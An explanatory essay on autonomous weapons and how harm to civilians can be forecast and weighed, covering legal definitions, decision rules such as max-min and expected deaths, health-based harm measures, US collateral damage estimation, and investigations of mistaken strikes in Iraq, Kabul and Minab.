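# Ethical decision rules for autonomous weapons and the prediction of harm to people

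## What is an autonomous weapon, and what does it decide?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Its sensors and software determine what it fires at and when. One example is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy developed to defend ships against approaching missiles and aircraft. It entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. The international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) writes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that during an engagement Phalanx searches, detects, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks for a kill without input from an operator.

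An autonomous weapon that fires at a missile over open water rarely endangers bystanders. Armed forces now want to use such weapons against other targets and in other places, where an attack can kill or injure people nobody meant to hit. To limit that harm, someone or something has to predict what each possible action would do to the people within reach, and then choose between the actions. A soldier with a rifle does both, well or badly, in the moment before firing. With an autonomous weapon, there may be no person deciding at that moment, so either a person has to do both earlier or the machine has to do them later.

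### What the definitions cover

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) how these weapons work. Sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, weight or speed. Software compares the readings with a target profile, a general description of a class of targets, such as the radar signature of one type of military vehicle. A match triggers the strike, so the user "cannot determine in advance who or what will be struck", nor exactly when or where. This process doesn't require artificial intelligence (AI). The ICRC counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, and also includes some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target.

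The US Department of Defense sets out its policy on these weapons in Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version covers any weapon that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). It expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises, so Phalanx is no less autonomous when a sailor is watching it, ready to stop it. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the Pentagon had dropped the word "human" before "operator", but the change matters little because the directive defines an operator as a person. The text may have changed since, because in June 2026 the president ordered an update within 90 days (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026).

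Both definitions rest on the word "select", which can mean two things. An operator picks a category, such as enemy tanks in a given valley, and the weapon then finds a particular tank. If "select" covers both steps, a human always does part of the selecting. If it covers only the second, the machine does all of it, and the definition leaves out the person who picked the category. Sari prefers to ask who does which part, which is more useful. People decide what kinds of things the weapon may attack, where, and for how long. The weapon determines which individual objects fit the description and when to fire. Its part is smaller than the phrase "killer robot" suggests, but lives can depend on it. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon set to strike utility trucks that soldiers have taken over, which civilians fleeing in similarly shaped trucks could trigger.

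### Piloted drones and software that advises

A drone with nobody aboard is not necessarily autonomous. If a pilot watches the camera feed, picks the target and fires, a person has made the whole decision from a distance. The Turkish broadcaster A News drew this distinction in a November 2026 explainer.

Some drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine are close to the boundary between autonomous weapons and other weapons. Many of them carry AI that takes control for the last 500 metres of the approach, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). If the pilot has already chosen the target, such a drone falls outside the ICRC's definition, which excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target a person has already defined. It falls within the definition if the software may pick a different vehicle during the approach.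 Public information does not always show how much a person was involved in a given attack.

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or estimates harm while a person decides whether to attack. One example is Israel's Habsora ("the Gospel"), which does not fire weapons itself. According to press reports that Sari cites, it compares telephone, imagery and location data, for instance to confirm that a flagged telephone number is at a particular address, and then suggests a target for intelligence analysts to check.

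Targeting software differs from an autonomous weapon in that a person makes at least one decision between the software's output and the explosion. In practice, that person may do little more than confirm what the software proposes. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system. The label matters less for predicting harm than the argument over it might suggest, because an analyst who approves a proposal in a few seconds relies on the software's forecast almost as heavily as a weapon would.

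### One attack, step by step

Suppose an armed force wants to destroy an enemy radar at the edge of a village. A person or machine must detect the radar, identify it, predict what an attack would do, choose a means, attack or abstain, and reassess afterwards. Military manuals divide this sequence differently. NATO has a deliberate process in six phases for targets its planners already know about, and a faster one (find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess) for targets that appear at short notice. Soldiers often call the whole sequence a "kill chain", a term that CNAS (2021), another Washington think tank, traces through the history of automated weapons.

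Machines already do much of the detecting. Project Maven, a Pentagon decision-support programme, applies computer vision to video and satellite images to find, classify and track objects. Identifying the radar means establishing that it is what it seems to be. The legal duty of distinction applies at this step, and it requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. People are much harder to identify than a radar, which is military by nature and stays so. A person can go from lawful target to protected within seconds, and the ICRC warns that, to a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look like one about to shoulder it.

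The next step is to forecast who will be in the village at that hour, how far blast and fragments will carry, and who would be killed or injured. The duty of proportionality requires such an estimate, because it forbids an attack whose expected incidental harm (death or injury to civilians, or damage to their property) would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. The estimate also bears on the choice of means, since a smaller warhead or a later hour might destroy the same radar and spare the house beside it. A third duty, precautions, requires attackers to do everything feasible to spare civilians, which includes verifying the target, choosing means that reduce incidental harm and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

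In NATO's deliberate targeting process, the proportionality assessment comes before a target is added to the approved list, and the attacking unit must still confirm that it is aiming at the right object. The reassessment after the attack covers whether it destroyed the radar, who it hurt, and what a second strike would do.

| Step | What existing systems automate | Does it need a forecast of harm to people? |
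|---|---|---|
| Detect | Much of it (Phalanx, Project Maven) | No |
| Identify | Part of it: autonomous weapons match profiles; Habsora proposes and analysts check | No, though the forecast depends on spotting civilians too |
| Forecast the effects | With today's autonomous weapons, people do this before activation | This is the forecast |
| Choose a means | Little in an autonomous weapon, which usually has one means of attack | Yes |
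| Attack or abstain | All of it in an autonomous weapon, usually under supervision | Yes |
| Reassess | Part of it: Phalanx checks whether it has stopped its target | Yes, before any further strike |

Sari concludes that no existing system automates the whole process of selecting targets. The steps missing from today's autonomous weapons are those in the middle of the table. Phalanx evaluates threats to the ship but doesn't estimate harm to bystanders, and a mine makes no estimates at all. Armed forces have mostly made up for this by limiting where they use autonomous weapons. The ICRC reports that they use most of them only where civilians are absent or kept out by measures such as barriers, typically against missiles, radars and warships, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. Mines are the exception, and the harm they caused to civilians led states to ban or restrict them.

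That arrangement will not last if the weapons move to places where civilians live, and the ICRC sees militaries broadening the targets and situations of use. US policy does not rule this out. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon Directive 3000.09 does not require a "human in the loop", a person who approves each attack, although it is commonly believed to. The US targeting doctrine of April 2026 goes further and envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, so the passage describes a tentative intention rather than current practice.

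Lawyers also disagree about when the checking has to happen. The ICRC holds that the people who activate an autonomous weapon must assess beforehand every strike it might make, across the whole area and for as long as it stays active. They can do this only if they limit the weapon tightly, because otherwise there are more possible strikes than a person could review. Sari answers that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual object attacked, which nobody has identified at activation, so part of the duty remains until the weapon has found something. He adds that assessing proportionality requires a verified target, so that assessment cannot be complete at activation either. His view implies that only the machine is present to carry out some of the checks the law requires, while the ICRC's view implies that nobody may lawfully activate a weapon that needs to carry out such checks on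 its own.

### From a forecast to a choice

In the earlier radar example, the attackers can fire from the north or from the west. Two civilians are within reach, a farmer in the field and a nurse in the nearest house. Once the forecast is ready, it gives each civilian's chance of dying. A payoff table shows these chances, with one row per action and one column per person. The figures are imaginary.

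| | Farmer | Nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Fire from the north | 40% chance of death | 0% |
| Fire from the west | 25% chance of death | 25% chance of death |

To choose a row of the table, a commander needs a decision rule, a procedure that takes the predicted outcomes of the available actions and returns one action. One possible rule is to choose the action with the fewest expected deaths, which is the number of deaths weighted by probability. Firing from the north gives 0.40 + 0 = 0.40 expected deaths and firing from the west gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, so under this rule the attack should come from the north. Another is the max-min rule, which compares only the worst-off person under each action and chooses the action whose worst-off person is better off. If the chance of dying measures how badly off someone is, that person's risk is 40% when firing from the north and 25% when firing from the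 west, so the attack should come from the west.

The same forecast therefore supports two opposite attacks, depending on the rule. Both rules use the same figures in the table, so a better sensor would not settle which rule is right. That depends on whether it is acceptable to put the farmer at high risk in order to bring the total down.

The rules also depend on the predictions. Without the four percentages, neither rule gives an answer. Wrong percentages may do more damage than missing ones, because the rule still gives an answer that looks just as reliable. If the nurse's real risk from the northern attack is 20%, perhaps because nobody noticed that her house is in the path of the fragments, the expected deaths from that attack are 0.60. A commander trying to minimise deaths has then chosen the deadlier attack despite applying the rule correctly.

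If the table had a third row for not attacking, both entries would be zero, and both rules would always choose that row. The table has no column for the people whom the enemy might kill with the help of the radar, and it leaves out military advantage. Whoever draws up a payoff table decides a good deal before any rule is applied, including which actions and whose lives to count.

Two separate questions follow. Can any person or machine predict an attack's effects on people well enough to fill in such a table? And which rule, if any, may a weapon use to choose from it?

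## How can harm to a person be turned into a number?

The percentages in the payoff table for the farmer and the nurse were made up, but a real machine would need a source for such figures. In *Ethics for Robots* (2019), the philosopher Derek Leben proposes an "ethics engine" modeled on a chess program, which represents the board, lists the possible moves, scores the resulting positions and picks a move. The ethics engine represents the people it could affect, lists the available actions, scores what each action would do to each person, and then applies a decision rule to choose an action.

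Leben expects the scoring of harm to draw the most scepticism. He answers that if nobody can measure harm, neither machines nor humans can make moral decisions. This claim is too strong, since anyone can tell that a lost leg is worse than a bruise without giving either a number. But a program that has to compare the risks to two strangers needs some kind of scale.

### Survival rates from past incidents

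Leben's basic measure is the probability that a person survives. The machine looks up records of similar people in similar incidents and counts how many survived. If 1 of 100 people of about the same age and size survived being hit by a car at 50 miles per hour, and 95 of another 100 survived at 10 miles per hour, the machine assigns survival probabilities of 1% and 95%. It also assigns a degree of confidence, which is higher the more closely the records resemble the current case.

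Confidence also depends on the number of records. One survivor in 100 is compatible with a true survival rate anywhere from almost zero to about 5%. *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions that summarises an earlier article by Leben, describes a car that can either brake and hit four pedestrians, leaving each with a 5% chance of survival, or swerve into a wall, leaving its passenger with a 1% chance. Under the max-min rule the car brakes, because 5% is better than 1%. If the two figures were swapped, it would swerve. A hundred records of each kind of crash would not be enough to distinguish these survival rates reliably, so whether the car brakes or swerves could depend on chance variation in the data.

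Harm is also easier to predict for cars than for weapons. Leben chose survival as his measure partly because huge databases of road deaths already exist, with speeds and angles of impact. An army using his method would need records of what a given warhead did to people at a given distance in a given type of building. Few people can collect such records during a war, which is one reason armed forces have their own estimation procedures.

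### Which facts about a person may count

Someone has to decide which facts make two people similar. Leben lets the machine use physical facts that affect how a person would fare, such as age, sex, size, bodily health and location. An old pedestrian is less likely to survive a crash than a young one, and a person inside a car has more protection than a person in front of it. Leben bars social facts, including race, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, occupation, economic class and political attitudes.

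Leben argues that these social facts are unlikely to affect how life and health are distributed. They are also weak evidence about individuals, because people within a group differ so much. Even if ice fishing is more popular among Norwegians than Italians, it doesn't follow that a particular Norwegian likes it. A guess based on group membership can be disrespectful even when it is correct, because it treats the person as an interchangeable member of the group. He would therefore keep the information from the machine rather than regulate its decisions.

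For a weapon, nationality is the most important item on the barred list, because a machine without data on people's nationality cannot directly give less weight to an enemy civilian than to a civilian on its own side.

The bar works less well for forecasting. Religion doesn't affect whether a person survives a blast, but it strongly affects whether two hundred people are in a mosque at midday on a Friday. A machine with no information about religion might predict that the building is almost empty. Leben permits the use of location, so the machine could use past attendance at the building instead, but it would then be using information about religion indirectly, through a pattern of places and times. It would be better to separate predicting harm from weighing it. A machine could use prayer times to predict who is at risk, as long as nobody's religion changes how much that risk counts.

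Designers may need the barred facts too. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, an article in the California Law Review, points out that removing bias from a predictive algorithm requires designers to know about protected characteristics and take them into account. If most survival records come from one population, the predictions for another may be wrong, and the obvious way to check is to compare the errors for the two. Designers could do this in testing and still withhold the data from the machine when it makes decisions. Leben seems to have kept his general position, since Carnegie Mellon University lists avoiding "irrelevant attributes" among the requirements in his 2025 book *AI Fairness*.

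The list of permitted features is also a problem. Leben writes that predictions from age, size and sex are not discrimination, because these are features of the individual's own body. Taken literally, that would let a weapon treat being a young man as evidence of being a fighter. His own point about variation within groups is a good argument against this.

### Change from the present state

Once the machine has predicted how a person would fare, it subtracts how the person is faring now:

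change = expected state − present state

Leben compares judging actions by final health with judging them by change in health, using an example of six people scored from 0 to 100. One person starts at 90 and the other five at 5. The first action brings everyone to 30. The second brings the healthy person to 99 and the others to 10. The first action gives the worst-off better final health, at 30 rather than 10. But it lowers the healthy person's score by 60 points, while the second action raises everyone's by at least 5. Leben prefers the second action because he thinks it is wrong to make one person worse off to improve things for others.

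Attacks rarely improve anyone's health, so the same measure has a different effect in war. In an invented case, a hospital patient has a 40% chance of surviving the coming year and a healthy worker has a 99% chance.

| | Patient's survival | Worker's survival | Lowest survival | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 40% | 99% | | |
| Attack near the hospital | 20% | 99% | 20% | 20 points |
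| Attack near the workshop | 40% | 60% | 40% | 39 points |

If the max-min rule compares final states, it selects the attack near the workshop, which leaves nobody below 40%. If it compares changes, it selects the attack near the hospital, where the largest loss is 20 points rather than 39.

Scoring by change therefore favours harming people who are already ill. Leben accepts this for rescue robots in extreme emergencies, where anyone left behind will almost certainly die. His method then saves the healthy first because they have "more to lose", and would let any number of sick people die to save one younger and healthier person. If weapons used this method, an attack on a hospital would score as one of the less harmful options, which is a strong reason not to score attacks this way.

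The result also depends on the period over which survival is predicted. Over the next hour, the patient and the worker are both almost certain to live, so a fatal blast reduces their chances of survival by about the same amount. Over a longer period, the patient's chance is much lower to begin with, so the blast reduces it by much less. Crash records are better suited to a short period, because they show who survived the crash. Leben's rescue examples, however, give sick people a lower starting chance, which makes more sense over months or years. A designer who picked the short period would avoid most of the problem with the hospital.

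### Injuries and life-years

Leben uses survival as a stand-in for health in general. He puts injuries on a single scale with death at the far end, though he is open to putting the most debilitating survivable injury there instead.

The probability of survival is a poor measure of harm when an attack maims people without killing them. Suppose one attack exposes a 30-year-old woman to a 2% risk of death and no other injury. Another exposes her to a 1% risk of death, but she will lose a leg if she survives. Judged on survival alone, the second attack is better. Survival figures also omit the years of nightmares a child may have after escaping uninjured, and the loss of a school or a job.

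Health economists have two measures that would count the leg. A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is one year in full health. A year in worse health counts as a fraction of a QALY, down to zero for a state as bad as being dead. A disability-adjusted life year (DALY) measures loss instead:

DALYs = years of life lost + (years lived with a disability × disability weight)

A disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Researchers commonly derive these weights from surveys in which people compare descriptions of health conditions.

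Suppose the woman has 50 years left and losing a leg has an invented weight of 0.2. In the second attack, she would lose an expected 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 years through the risk of death and 0.99 × 50 × 0.2 = 9.9 years through the injury, or 10.4 in total. In the first, she would lose 0.02 × 50 = 1 year, so the ranking reverses and the second attack now counts as more harmful. Depression and post-traumatic stress can have weights too, if someone can predict how many people will develop them. Losing a school or job still doesn't count unless it damages health, and indirect deaths, such as those after a hospital loses power, must be forecast separately.

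In a note, Leben considers multiplying a person's chance of survival by the QALYs they have left. If person A has a 50% chance of survival and 30 QALYs left, and person B has an 80% chance and 5 QALYs left, the results are 15 for A and 4 for B. Which of them is worse off again depends on whether the machine compares final states or changes. B is worse off when final states are compared, because 4 is less than 15. If both were safe beforehand, A is worse off when changes are compared, because A has lost 15 expected QALYs and B only 1.

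The usual objection to life-year measures is that they give less weight to the lives of old and disabled people. A weapon following a rule that minimises lost years would kill five 75-year-olds with ten years left each, a total loss of 50 years, to spare one 25-year-old with 55 years left. Disability has a similar effect. If a year with paraplegia counts as 0.7, killing a paraplegic man with 40 years left means a loss of 28 QALYs, while killing his non-disabled neighbour of the same age means a loss of 40. A rule that minimises lost QALYs would therefore favour killing the paraplegic man, adding to the disadvantage he already has from his disability.

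Defenders reply that using the measure means counting years, not judging what people are worth. This reply has some force for age, because everyone who grows old was young first, so a rule that favours the young can treat people alike over a whole life. Leben also thinks it plausible that self-interested people would favour whoever had more QALYs left if they chose from the original position, in which the political philosopher John Rawls imagines people choosing principles without knowing who they will be. But Leben says this argument is risky for a follower of Rawls, because the measure comes close to weighing people by their social value, and he also expects public outrage.

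The reply is much weaker for disability, because disability is not a stage of life that everyone passes through. A better answer is to use the weights only for injuries that the attack causes, and to count a death as the same loss whether or not the person was disabled. DALYs partly do this, since they normally calculate the years lost to a death from the person's age, with no deduction for an existing disability. The planner still has to count only the harm the attack causes. If he adds up all the disability in the area after the attack, a disabled person's death will count as a smaller loss, because the years that person would have lived with a disability are no longer in the total. This method also still counts an old person's death as a smaller loss than a young person's. To treat them equally, the planner would have to give every death the same value.

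QALY scores would also be hard to collect. Philosophical Disquisitions notes that a car would need everyone's score before it acted, perhaps from devices that people had to carry, and that this would cause serious social harm. Civilians are even less likely to share their medical records with an enemy. An autonomous weapon would probably have to use averages, which would remove much of the detail and the unequal treatment based on it, though the weapon might still treat people differently because of a wheelchair or a child's height.

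### Lost opportunity, and how to combine it with health

Leben follows Rawls in counting "primary goods", the things people need whatever else they want. He lists these as life, health, opportunity and essential resources. Opportunity includes a person's own capacities, such as sight and movement, and external conditions, such as schooling and freedom to travel.

Leben measures a group's lost opportunity by how under-represented it is in a large and varied sample of ordinary activities, such as having a family, owning a home, getting a degree and having a career. In his example, blind people make up 0.01% of the population but only 0.001% of the people in the sample. Leben concludes that blindness restricts opportunity by 10%, but on his measure the restriction is 90%, because blind people's share of the sample is one tenth of their share of the population. A 10% restriction would put their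 share of the sample at 0.009%. He then compares them with people who lack a basic education, who in his example make up 30% of the population and 3% of the sample. He is right that the two restrictions are equal, but both are 90%.

This measure has flaws even when the arithmetic is correct. Leben himself calls it crude, and admits that it cannot distinguish what blind people can't do because of their blindness from what they can't do because of discrimination. It also counts some choices as restrictions, such as when 80-year-olds aren't studying for a degree because they don't want to.

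If an attack threatens both a person's health and their opportunities, the machine has to combine the two losses. A weighted sum would require knowing how much the person values each, and people differ. In Leben's example, one person would accept random police searches in return for fewer terrorist attacks, while another would find such a society not worth living in. When there is time, he wants the machine to request the person's choice, which overrides the default values if it is informed. The greater the possible loss, the more carefully the machine must check that the person understands and is choosing freely. A weapon will rarely have time to do this, and the people near its target would be very unlikely to consent.

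When a person's preferences are unknown, Leben applies the max-min rule to that person's separate goods. The machine compares how much each action would damage each good, and picks the action whose worst damage is smallest. A robot may therefore restrict someone's movement to save his life, or injure him slightly to free him from a kidnapper.

This avoids explicit weights, but only by assuming that a 10-point loss of health is as bad as a 10-point loss of opportunity. Suppose a robot must either blind a man or expose him to a 50% risk of death. With Leben's figure of 10% for blindness, the robot blinds him, but with the corrected figure of 90%, it exposes him to the risk of death, because 90 is a bigger loss than 50. Most people would probably rather lose their sight than take that risk, so the scale has a fault that the incorrect figure had hidden.

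### One forecast, several summaries

Even with an agreed scale, someone has to choose which number to take from the forecast. Suppose a house near a target is empty with probability 0.6 and holds four residents with probability 0.4. If they are at home, an attack kills each with probability 0.25, independently of the others.

The expected number of deaths is 0.4 × 4 × 0.25 = 0.4. Each resident's chance of survival is 1 − (0.4 × 0.25) = 0.9. If the residents are at home, all four survive with probability 0.75⁴, or about 0.32, so at least one dies with probability 0.68. The overall chance of at least one death is about 0.27, which is 0.68 multiplied by the 0.4 chance that they are at home.

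The attacker could instead wait until the target passes a hut. One watchman is always inside, and he would die with probability 0.3.

| | House, occupied with probability 0.4 | House, occupied with probability 0.8 | Hut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Lowest survival probability | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Chance of at least one death | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

The expected-deaths rule uses the first row, so with the original forecast it selects the attack near the hut. The max-min rule uses the second row and selects the attack near the house, because each resident has a 90% chance of survival and the watchman has only a 70% chance. A rule that minimises the chance of killing anyone uses the third row and also selects the attack near the house, by a narrow margin.

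If the true probability that the residents are at home is 0.8, the expected deaths double to 0.8. The rule that minimises the chance of killing anyone now selects the hut. The max-min rule still selects the house, even though attacking it would kill more than twice as many people on average as attacking the hut. The mistake was about who was at home, so a better model of the blast would not have revealed it. Leben suggests that cars use average occupancy when their sensors cannot tell how many people a vehicle holds. Under the original forecast, the average for this house is 1.6 residents, although it always holds either none or four.

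The deaths may not be independent either. Suppose the roof falls in and kills everyone at home, again with probability 0.25. With the original occupancy, expected deaths are still 0.4 and each resident's survival probability is still 0.9, so the expected-deaths rule and the max-min rule give the same answers as before. But the chance of at least one death falls from 27% to 10%, and the chance that the whole household dies rises from about 0.2% to 10%. A payoff table with one survival probability per person is the same for both attacks.

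## How do armed forces estimate civilian harm, and how accurate are they?

Armed forces estimate civilian harm by combining weapon tests, maps and tables of how many people usually occupy a given kind of building, a procedure they call collateral damage estimation. They don't have the injury records that Leben's method would need. The fullest public description of the procedure is a US military instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). A later version, which Defense Daily describes as classified, has replaced it, so some details may have changed. NATO uses a closely related method. The French military's joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), presents estimation as a "decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework".

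### From a circle on a map to a casualty estimate

The American method consists of five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects? Would another weapon, or another way of using the same one, spare them and still achieve the attack's objective? If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause? Would that number be excessive relative to the expected military advantage, or high enough that a more senior commander has to decide?

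To find out who is within range, the analyst draws a circle around the target. Its radius allows for the reach of the warhead and for the chance of a miss. A weapon can miss because it lands away from its aim point or because the target's coordinates are wrong. For each of these errors, the method takes the distance that the error stays within 90% of the time, and combines the two distances:

total error = √(delivery error² + location error²)

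Hypothetical errors of 6 and 8 metres would give a total error of 10 metres (the square root of the sum of their squares). If fragments were dangerous out to 150 metres, simply adding the total error would give a radius of 160 metres.

The analyst then uses satellite images and a no-strike list of protected places to look for homes, schools, hospitals and other civilian objects inside the circle. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise, the estimate is "high" and the analyst goes on to the next of five levels, where tighter restrictions on the weapon usually make the circle smaller.

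| Level | What the analyst does | Risk allowed at the edge of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirms the identification, checks for civilian uses and toxic hazards, and draws a circle large enough for almost any non-nuclear US weapon | Less than a 10% chance of serious wounds to an unprotected person standing in the open |
| 2 | Redraws the circle for guided weapons as a group | Same as level 1 |
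| 3 | Redraws it for a particular kind of bomb or shell | Same as level 1 |
| 4 | Requires most bombs to explode underground or inside the target, and considers how well nearby buildings resist blast | Less than 1% structural damage to nearby buildings |
| 5 | Estimates the number of casualties | None: the estimate goes to the commander |

Level 4 assumes that civilians are indoors, where walls protect them from fragments and the main danger is that the building collapses. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that they had not characterised the effects of debris thrown by the blast, although operations had shown it to be a significant hazard.

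An analyst can also recommend a direction of attack, because most fragments fly forward, or move the aim point away from a house.

At level 5, the analyst uses a table of the number of people per 1,000 square feet in each kind of building during the day, evening and night. Suppose a block of flats has 4,000 square feet of floor space and the table gives five people per 1,000 square feet at night. The analyst assumes 20 people are inside and multiplies this by a casualty factor for the weapon. With an invented factor of 0.25, the estimate is five casualties. If the daytime density is two people per 1,000 square feet, the estimate falls to two, which is a reason to attack by day.

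These tables give figures for a typical building, not the one under attack. Commanders can replace the figures with better local information, such as observations of people's daily routines. Even then, the Joint Chiefs say that nobody should present the result as a precise "casualty count".

The result gives a total for a building, so it cannot serve as a payoff table for the max-min rule, which needs the risk to each person. The limits at levels 1 to 3 do concern one person's risk, but they give the same result for a crowd as for a single passer-by. If 100 people stood just outside the circle, each with a risk just under 10%, the attack could seriously wound almost ten of them and the estimate would still be "low". The actual risk should be smaller, because the published radii are rounded up.

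### When a strike needs higher approval

A non-combatant casualty value is the number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needs approval from a higher authority. In 2015, the Joint Chiefs called it the "primary decision aid" at level 5. If the value were three, a commander could approve the daytime attack on the flats himself but would need higher approval for the night attack. He would still have to judge the separate legal question of whether the expected toll was excessive.

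The United States removed these values from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski, then the Washington director of Human Rights Watch, told the publication that without such a value nothing forces commanders to discuss how many civilian casualties are acceptable. The values could also block strikes, and General Lloyd Austin was known for giving commanders flexibility when that happened. Officers may come to treat the value as an allowance and stop looking for ways to reduce a toll that is already below it.

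### What the method excludes

The method assumes that the weapon will work as designed. It does not account for people whose presence nobody can predict, such as pedestrians and passengers in passing cars, or for secondary explosions, which happen when an attack sets off stored fuel or ammunition. The published radii assume rolling terrain and soft soil, but fragments can be dangerous much further away on flat, open ground.

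These omissions all make the estimate too low, and rounding up the radii may not make up for that. There are good reasons for each of them; for example, nobody can know which cars will pass. Leaving out passers-by matters most for a weapon that waits above a road for a vehicle to attack, because most of the people in danger there are in traffic.

The 2015 instruction exempts tank guns, machine guns and aircraft guns of up to 105 millimetres from the formal estimate, although commanders must still consider distinction and proportionality when they use them. A ground robot armed with a machine gun would therefore need no formal estimate. When time is short, aircrew or a forward observer can make a quick verbal estimate instead of the formal one. The Joint Chiefs call this a "degraded mode" that increases risk.

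The biggest assumption is that the target has been identified correctly. The analyst must check that someone has identified it, but identifying it is mainly other people's job. The Joint Chiefs state in a footnote that "most collateral damage incidents result from target misidentification". The calculation of weapon effects, the most elaborate part of the procedure, therefore does little to address the most common cause of these incidents.

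### What investigators found on the ground

For *The Uncounted*, the journalists Khan and Gopal (2017) checked how often air strikes by the US-led coalition against Islamic State had killed civilians in Iraq. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, called their work the first large, methodical ground survey of strikes in that war. They visited nearly 150 bombing sites in northern Iraq between April 2016 and June 2017 (Common Dreams, 2017) and found that one in five coalition strikes had killed a civilian. That rate was 31 times higher than the coalition's, which had acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes, or about one in 157 (Democracy Now!, 2017).

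Other forces were also bombing the area, so the journalists had to establish which strikes were the coalition's. Transform Defence's *The human tragedies of ‘precision’ bombings* (2018) reproduces their check. Air Force analysts classed 30 of the strikes as "probable" coalition strikes, and six of those had killed at least 21 civilians. When the journalists widened the test to 65 sites within 600 metres of a recorded strike, 15 strikes had killed at least 54 civilians. The share of strikes that killed civilians was 20% in the first group and 23% in the second, so the finding doesn't depend much on how strictly the sites are matched.

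Thirty strikes is a small sample, and even if they had been chosen at random, six out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 37%. They were not chosen at random. They came from three areas of northern Iraq, and the rate elsewhere may have been lower. But even 10% would be about 15 times the coalition's figure.

Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* argues that critics focus on operations that went wrong and neglect those in which precautions worked. This is a fair criticism of arguments based on a few notorious attacks, but it applies less to Khan and Gopal, who also counted the strikes that killed nobody.

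Their survey compares the deaths they found with the deaths the coalition acknowledged afterwards, so it doesn't directly measure the accuracy of forecasts. Testing a forecast requires both the number of deaths predicted before each strike and the number of people who died.

Khan obtained about 1,300 of the Pentagon's assessments of alleged civilian casualties, and The New York Times published the results in 2021. The military had counted 1,417 civilians killed by air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and at least 188 in Afghanistan since 2018. The newspaper found that officials had dismissed many allegations with little evaluation, and its reporters on the ground found hundreds of deaths that the military had not counted. According to Utrecht University, Khan attributed the failures mostly to flawed intelligence, confirmation bias and misidentified targets. The files cover only strikes that someone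 had complained about or flagged, so they cannot show how often strikes in general went wrong.

### Wrong targets and unseen people

On 20 September 2015, coalition aircraft bombed the Mosul homes of Basim Razzo and his brother, which the military had mistaken for bomb factories. The attack killed four members of the family, and official figures counted all four as Islamic State, according to *One in Five US Airstrikes in Iraq Kills Civilians*. The bombs hit the buildings they were aimed at, so even a perfect model of blast and fragments would not have changed the outcome.

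The attackers also had the wrong target in Kabul on 29 August 2021, when a US drone killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Its operators had followed a white Toyota for hours, believing that the driver was working for Islamic State and carrying explosives. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The Air Force inspector general, Sami Said, concluded that confirmation bias and poor communication had contributed to the mistake. He also found that video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the strike. The attackers made two separate errors when they misidentified the driver and missed the children around him. If they had noticed the children, they might have called off the attack while still believing that Ahmadi was an enemy.

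Errors about the weapon's effect are harder to find in the public record. In March 2017, a US bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul brought down a building and killed more than 100 civilians sheltering inside. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, concluded that the attackers had not known about the civilians and that the bomb had set off explosives stored by Islamic State. Some residents disputed that the explosives existed. If Central Command was right, the attack involved both undetected civilians and a secondary explosion, which the estimation method leaves out.

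### Outdated data at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. The strikes killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Iranian officials gave a higher toll.

The school had once been part of an Iranian naval base. NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) found from old satellite images that a wall had separated it from the base since sometime between 2013 and 2016. Images from 2018 showed a football pitch and brightly painted buildings. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that an American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected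 to the main targeting database. The main database still listed the site as military.

Planners used satellite images about seven years old, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. The 2015 instruction required analysts to warn the commander about the added risk if they had no image less than 90 days old. Because its replacement is classified, outsiders cannot tell whether that rule still applied.

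The speed of the campaign made such an error harder to catch. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Zee News reports in *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* that staff had previously spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, but now did much of this work in minutes with the Maven Smart System, targeting software made by the American company Palantir. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to detect old or contradictory intelligence. No one from a civilian-harm team reviewed the site.

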